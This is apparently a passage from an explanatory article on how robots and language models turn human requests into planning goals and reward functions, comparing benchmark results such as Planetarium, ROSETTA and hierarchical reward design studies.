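Suppose the expert wanted the agent either to eat or to stay at the water, and both are equally likely at first. Fetching food would keep the agent fed for about 46 of 200 steps. Even if β is only 0.05, which assumes a fairly careless designer, there is only a 9% chance that an expert who wanted the agent to eat would write a reward function that keeps it at the water. The chance is at least 50% for an expert who wanted it at the water. The probability that the expert wanted the agent to eat therefore falls to 15% or less.

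If the food then moves to three steps away, the literal agent correctly fetches it despite the bad reward function, because the shorter trip earns slightly more than staying at the water. The inferring agent has learned the wrong aim from that reward function, and it stays at the water if it acts on the average of its beliefs.

The experiments with robots that ask questions have a similar weakness. In simulations for the October paper, the robot sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one. It then threw away good information and did worse than a robot with the correct diagnosis until people's answers made up for the loss. Naming the right feature could also do harm. When the robot kept its old beliefs and always directed people to the poorly taught feature, it eventually learned less than when it named no feature, because people's answers gave it no information about how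 to balance that feature against the others.

With goals, a wrong guess also hides the person's mistake. Someone who writes the impossible suitcase goal may want the robot to put the suitcase down at B or to wait there holding it. A literal planner would do neither, which would alert the person to the mistake. A planner that guesses will do one or the other, and the person will find out only by watching the robot.

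## How language models turn plain requests into goals and reward functions

A person can type a request in ordinary words and have a language model write the objective, instead of writing facts or points by hand. The model can write a planning goal, which a planner uses to compute the actions. Or it can write reward code, a short program that calculates the points for each step. A learning algorithm then trains an agent to collect those points.

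Language models usually write planning goals in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a task into two files. The domain file lists the possible kinds of facts and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the goal and the facts that hold at the start.

### One request on both routes

Suppose someone tells the robot in the suitcase world, "Take the suitcase to B, but stay off the wet floor." The direct corridor is wet, and a dry detour takes four more steps.

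For a planner, the language model turns the first half of the sentence into the fact "the suitcase is at B". The second half has no matching fact, because the final state doesn't show which way the robot came, so the model has to create one. It can add "the robot has stayed off the wet floor" to the starting facts, make entering the wet corridor delete this fact, and include the fact in the goal. The planner then chooses the detour.

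The model can write reward code that gives 50 points for exiting with the suitcase at B and subtracts a penalty for entering the wet corridor, but the sentence contains no number for the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct trip earns 36.45 points before the penalty, as in the original suitcase task, and the detour earns 50 × 0.9⁷ = 23.91. The penalty applies on the robot's second action, so it is discounted once. The robot therefore takes the detour only if the penalty is above about 13.9, and with a penalty of 10 it walks through the water.

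If the dry corridor is closed, the planner reports that no plan exists, but a robot with a penalty of 20 delivers the suitcase through the wet corridor because it still earns 36.45 − 18 = 18.45 points. The person might have wanted either outcome, and the request doesn't specify which.

Both routes also need information about the robot's world, such as which object "the suitcase" refers to and whether any variable records that the floor is wet. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that reward code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour if the available variables leave out part of the task.

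### Why a goal that a planner can solve may still be wrong

If someone asks for the red block on the blue one and the model writes "the blue block is on the red block", the file is still valid PDDL. The planner finds a plan, and the robot builds the wrong tower. The planner's input doesn't include the original request, so it can't detect the mistake.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often language models write planning problem files that are valid but don't match the request. Its benchmark has 145,918 text descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file, from three standard planning domains that involve stacking blocks, carrying balls and painting floor tiles. The model receives the text and the domain file and writes the problem file. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model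 the researchers trained for the task got 34.2% correct.

Two files can state the same goal in different ways, so checking correctness takes more than comparing their text. With only three blocks, the goal "a is on b" and "b is on c" also guarantees that c is on the table, nothing is on a, and the robot's hand is empty. A goal listing all five facts is equivalent to one listing only the first two. The benchmark's algorithm turns both files into graphs and adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is achieved. It then checks whether the graphs match after renaming the objects. If the text asks only for "a tower of height 3", any choice of blocks counts.

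GPT-4o may have understood more than 24.8% of the goals, because a file also failed if the starting situation was wrong. Many errors came from models adding object types that the domain file didn't have, apparently because other versions of the same domains use them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored those types.

### Newer results for planning goals

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still cites the range of 24.8% to 34.2% for correct PDDL, which comes from 2024 models. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, on the same benchmark. The model could correct its files up to twice using feedback from a parser, a planner and a critic, which was the same model with a different prompt. The final files were correct 26.7% of the time, or 41.7% when the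 model was given one worked example first.

Even with that much feedback, some wrong files passed every automatic check. The published rates imply that, with the worked example, 35 of 60 files passed, and 12 of those 35 did not match the correct answer. The critic was the weak point, agreeing with Rosa and colleagues on 13 of the 24 outputs they inspected themselves. They judged 17 of the 24 faithful to the text, so a critic that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often.

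Feedback can also damage a good file. In three domains from another benchmark, AutoPlanBench, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% after the corrections. The comparison was strict, so a file that fails it may still describe the task correctly. But a critic that rejects many faithful files would likely cause such a drop.

Results are much better when the model writes only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from mid-2025 on 90 informal goals for video games and standard planning domains. Employees of their company, which uses planning to test games, wrote the goals, and more than half came from people with no experience of PDDL. The domain could not express 45 of the goals, and the correct answer for those was to say so. All six models scored between 92% and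 96%.

The table puts these results side by side.

| Test | What the model writes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, GPT-4o | Objects, starting facts and goal | 24.8% |
| Rosa and colleagues, same benchmark | Objects, starting facts and goal | 26.7%, or 41.7% with an example |
| Rosa and colleagues, AutoPlanBench | Objects, starting facts and goal | 84.2%, or 71.4% with an example |
| Balyo and colleagues | Goal only, or a refusal | 92% to 96% |

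The AutoPlanBench row covers the domains where Rosa and colleagues could check meaning as well as form. Its scores are high partly because software generated the descriptions from the correct files, so the text lists nearly every fact the model has to write. On the older benchmark, many descriptions only summarise the situation, so the model has to work out the individual facts. The low percentages don't represent the best current models, but Rosa and colleagues report the same general pattern for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These models' files often pass the automatic checks but match the reference less reliably.

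Based on the published rates, the six models in the study by Balyo and colleagues made 33 errors in total. In 18 of them, a model wrote a goal for a request that the domain couldn't express. Only about five were wrong goals for requests that it could express. The models wrote many more goals for requests that couldn't be expressed before Balyo and colleagues added a list of possible reasons for this to the prompt. They seem to have refined the prompt on some of the benchmarks used for the final scores, which could make those scores slightly too high.

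### One extra sentence

Requests that restrict how a task is done, such as "stay off the wet floor", are harder to translate than requests that only name a result. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one sentence to each task in a set about stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. Some sentences changed the starting situation or the goal. Others restricted what could happen on the way, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after."

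The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans. For Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the study, the share fell by about 30%. Huang and colleagues judged each plan by running it in a correct model of the task, so a translation didn't have to match any particular file.

The rule about the red and yellow blocks shows why this is difficult. A list of final facts can't express it, so the model has to add a new fact that records which block moved last and then change the actions so that they update it. PDDL3, a later version of the language, has special syntax for some restrictions of this kind. But models did worse with PDDL3 than with ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors, probably from having seen less PDDL3 in training.

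### Whether people translate better than models

These percentages lack a human baseline. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) provides one for a different kind of translation. In that study, 230 people placed troops in the board game Risk and described their strategy in about 100 words on average. Before writing the description, each player rated six aims, such as "maximize battles", from −100 to 100 and chose up to eight constraints, such as having troops on a certain continent. These ratings and choices served as the correct answers.

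Tambwekar and colleagues then trained a small language model to recover the answers from the text and the troop positions. They compared it with 114 human interpreters and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They counted an aim as correct if its rating fell in the correct range out of five.

| Interpreter | Aims correct, out of 6 | Constraints correct, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
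| People | 1.87 | 4.28 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model was significantly better than both people and ChatGPT. But it was trained on about a thousand strategies with the players' own ratings, while the human interpreters saw one worked example, so some of its lead may come from having learned how players typically use the scale. We can infer little about today's models from the comparison with ChatGPT.

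The paper calls the six aims "goals", but a rating of how much someone wants to fight is closer to a weight in a reward function than to a planning goal. People recovered 31% of these ratings, while picking one of the five ranges at random would give 20%. They recovered 54% of the constraints, which resemble the facts in a planning goal. The two percentages come from different scoring rules, so they don't prove that facts are easier to recover than weights, but they are consistent with the wet floor problem, where the text states what to avoid but not how strongly. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that players also differed in what they meant by a given rating, in which case part of the correct answer was not in the text.

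### From a sentence to reward code

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, popularized the use of language models to write reward functions. The language model writes reward code, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code after reading a summary of the training, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The Eureka paper's title claims "human-level reward design", which invites comparison with reward functions that experts wrote by hand. Eureka relies on a known measure of success to choose between versions of the code, and a person with a new request usually has no such measure.

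Later systems run the loop with less computation or extend it to other kinds of data. CARD revises the code using examples of behaviour, without training a new agent for every revision. PROF works from recorded data, and another method writes reward functions from video demonstrations.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses requests about how an agent should do a long task. In one of its simulated kitchens, a robot carries apples and eggs to the sink. The request is to alternate between the two and to avoid a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action, so it can't take into account what the robot delivered last. A planning goal has the same limitation unless someone adds a fact that records the last delivery.

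Their solution divides the task into subtasks, such as "pick up an egg", and has the language model write two reward functions:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) gives points for starting subtask o in state s after finishing subtask o⁻. It can reward alternation because it includes the previous subtask.
- r_L(s, o, a) gives points for taking action a in state s during subtask o. It can penalise the stool only while the robot is dealing with an egg.

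Qian and colleagues compared this method with the usual single "flat" reward function. GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each method in each domain. In a salad-making domain, the request was to chop the ingredients in a certain order, which a flat reward function can express in principle. Only one flat candidate produced the requested order. Based on the reported percentages, 14 of the 24 two-level candidates completed the salad, and 13 of those chopped the ingredients in the requested order.

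In the user study, 30 people watched videos of the trained agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written request. They didn't know which method had produced each video. Half judged the salad domain and half a rescue domain, where the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the next and avoid dangerous zones while carrying them.

| Request | Flat | Two-level |
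|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue: overall match | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Salad: chop in the given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The two methods received similar ratings for avoiding dangerous zones. A flat reward function can express this behavior because the state shows whether the agent is carrying anything.

People saw only agents that had completed the task, so the high ratings leave out the failures. The researchers also wrote the requests, so a rating of 5 means the behaviour matched the text, but not necessarily that it would have satisfied someone with their own request. For the two-level method, the researchers did part of the translation themselves by supplying the list of subtasks and splitting each request into a part about order and a part about execution. The flat method received a single combined description.

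### Requests in people's own words

In *ROSETTA* (2025), Srivastava, Wang and colleagues let people phrase their own requests. A person watched a video of a simulated robot arm and said what should change, for example "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." or "Actually red". One language model identified what the comment referred to and planned the stages of the new task, and another wrote the reward code. After training, the person chose the best of several behaviours and could ask for another change.

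Across 116 such requests, people were more satisfied than before 86% of the time. The agents succeeded 87% of the time on average, as measured by their own reward code. ROSETTA also did better than Eureka and an earlier system, Text2Reward, except on simple corrections that left the task unchanged, where the results were similar. Each system got only one round in this comparison, although Eureka and Text2Reward rely on several rounds of feedback about a fixed task.

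Success in training is only weak evidence that the reward code specifies the right objective, just as solvability is only weak evidence that a planning goal is correct. Srivastava and colleagues report that when a request was worded unusually, the language model sometimes returned the old reward function almost unchanged, and the agent then scored well on a task that nobody had requested. In about a third of cases, people chose a behaviour that did not have the highest success rate.

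One person asked for the robot to push a ball along the table to a spot next to a bin, instead of picking it up. The agents with high success rates picked it up anyway. The reward code penalised opening the gripper, but the points for reaching the exact spot outweighed that penalty. The person preferred an agent that pushed the ball gently but never got it to the spot, and had a success rate of zero. The person cared more about pushing than about the ball's final position, but hadn't said so in the request.

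### No common test of the two routes

None of these studies compares the goals and reward functions that models produce from the same requests. Huang and colleagues come closest. They translated the same requests into four formal languages and also had models write plans directly, but they did not include reward code.

The existing scores can't be compared directly because each test measures something different. Zuo and colleagues compare the model's file with a correct one, while Qian and colleagues ask people about behaviour after removing the agents that failed. In ROSETTA, people rate the behaviour they have already picked as the best. Equally good translations could therefore score 90% on one test and 80% on another.

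A fair test would have one language model write both a goal and a reward function for each request, using only requests that both forms can express. Researchers would then run the planner on the goal and compute the best behaviour for the reward function directly, instead of training an agent, so that learning failures aren't counted as translation failures. Both routes would also need the same description of the world, since a model that receives a complete domain file has much less to invent. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a harder planning test in which the model has to infer the kinds of facts and the actions' preconditions and effects.

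### What the request leaves out

If a request leaves out a requirement, a language model can only guess it from general knowledge or from what it knows about the person and the situation.

Suppose 100 people ask a robot to take a suitcase to point B. Seventy want it standing upright and 30 want it lying flat, but none of them mentions this. A language model with no other information writes the same objective for all of them, and that objective is wrong for at least 30, even if the model has learned that upright is more common.

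Some guesses are safer than this one. If the other 70 people didn't care how the suitcase ended up, the model could add "the suitcase is lying flat" to every goal and satisfy everyone, unless laying the suitcase flat took much longer or was impossible.

A language model has to guess more when it writes reward code, because it must guess every number. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for a walking task in a single attempt. The function penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although the task treats neither as a mistake. It also rewarded not moving forward, so the rest of the learning system first had to cancel that effect.

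Whether a model should guess depends on its instructions. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) prompts one version of the model to infer any missing information. Balyo and colleagues instructed theirs to refuse requests that were too ambiguous. A model can also keep several interpretations open. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) gives the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The model should infer that the traveller likes JetBlue but remain uncertain whether they like expensive flights.

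People can also clarify ambiguous parts of a request by answering the model's questions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translation into linear temporal logic was 86.1% accurate with interactive clarification and 44.4% accurate without it. But such clarification starts from the words in the request, so asking "Which suitcase?" would not reveal that there is a glass vase inside.
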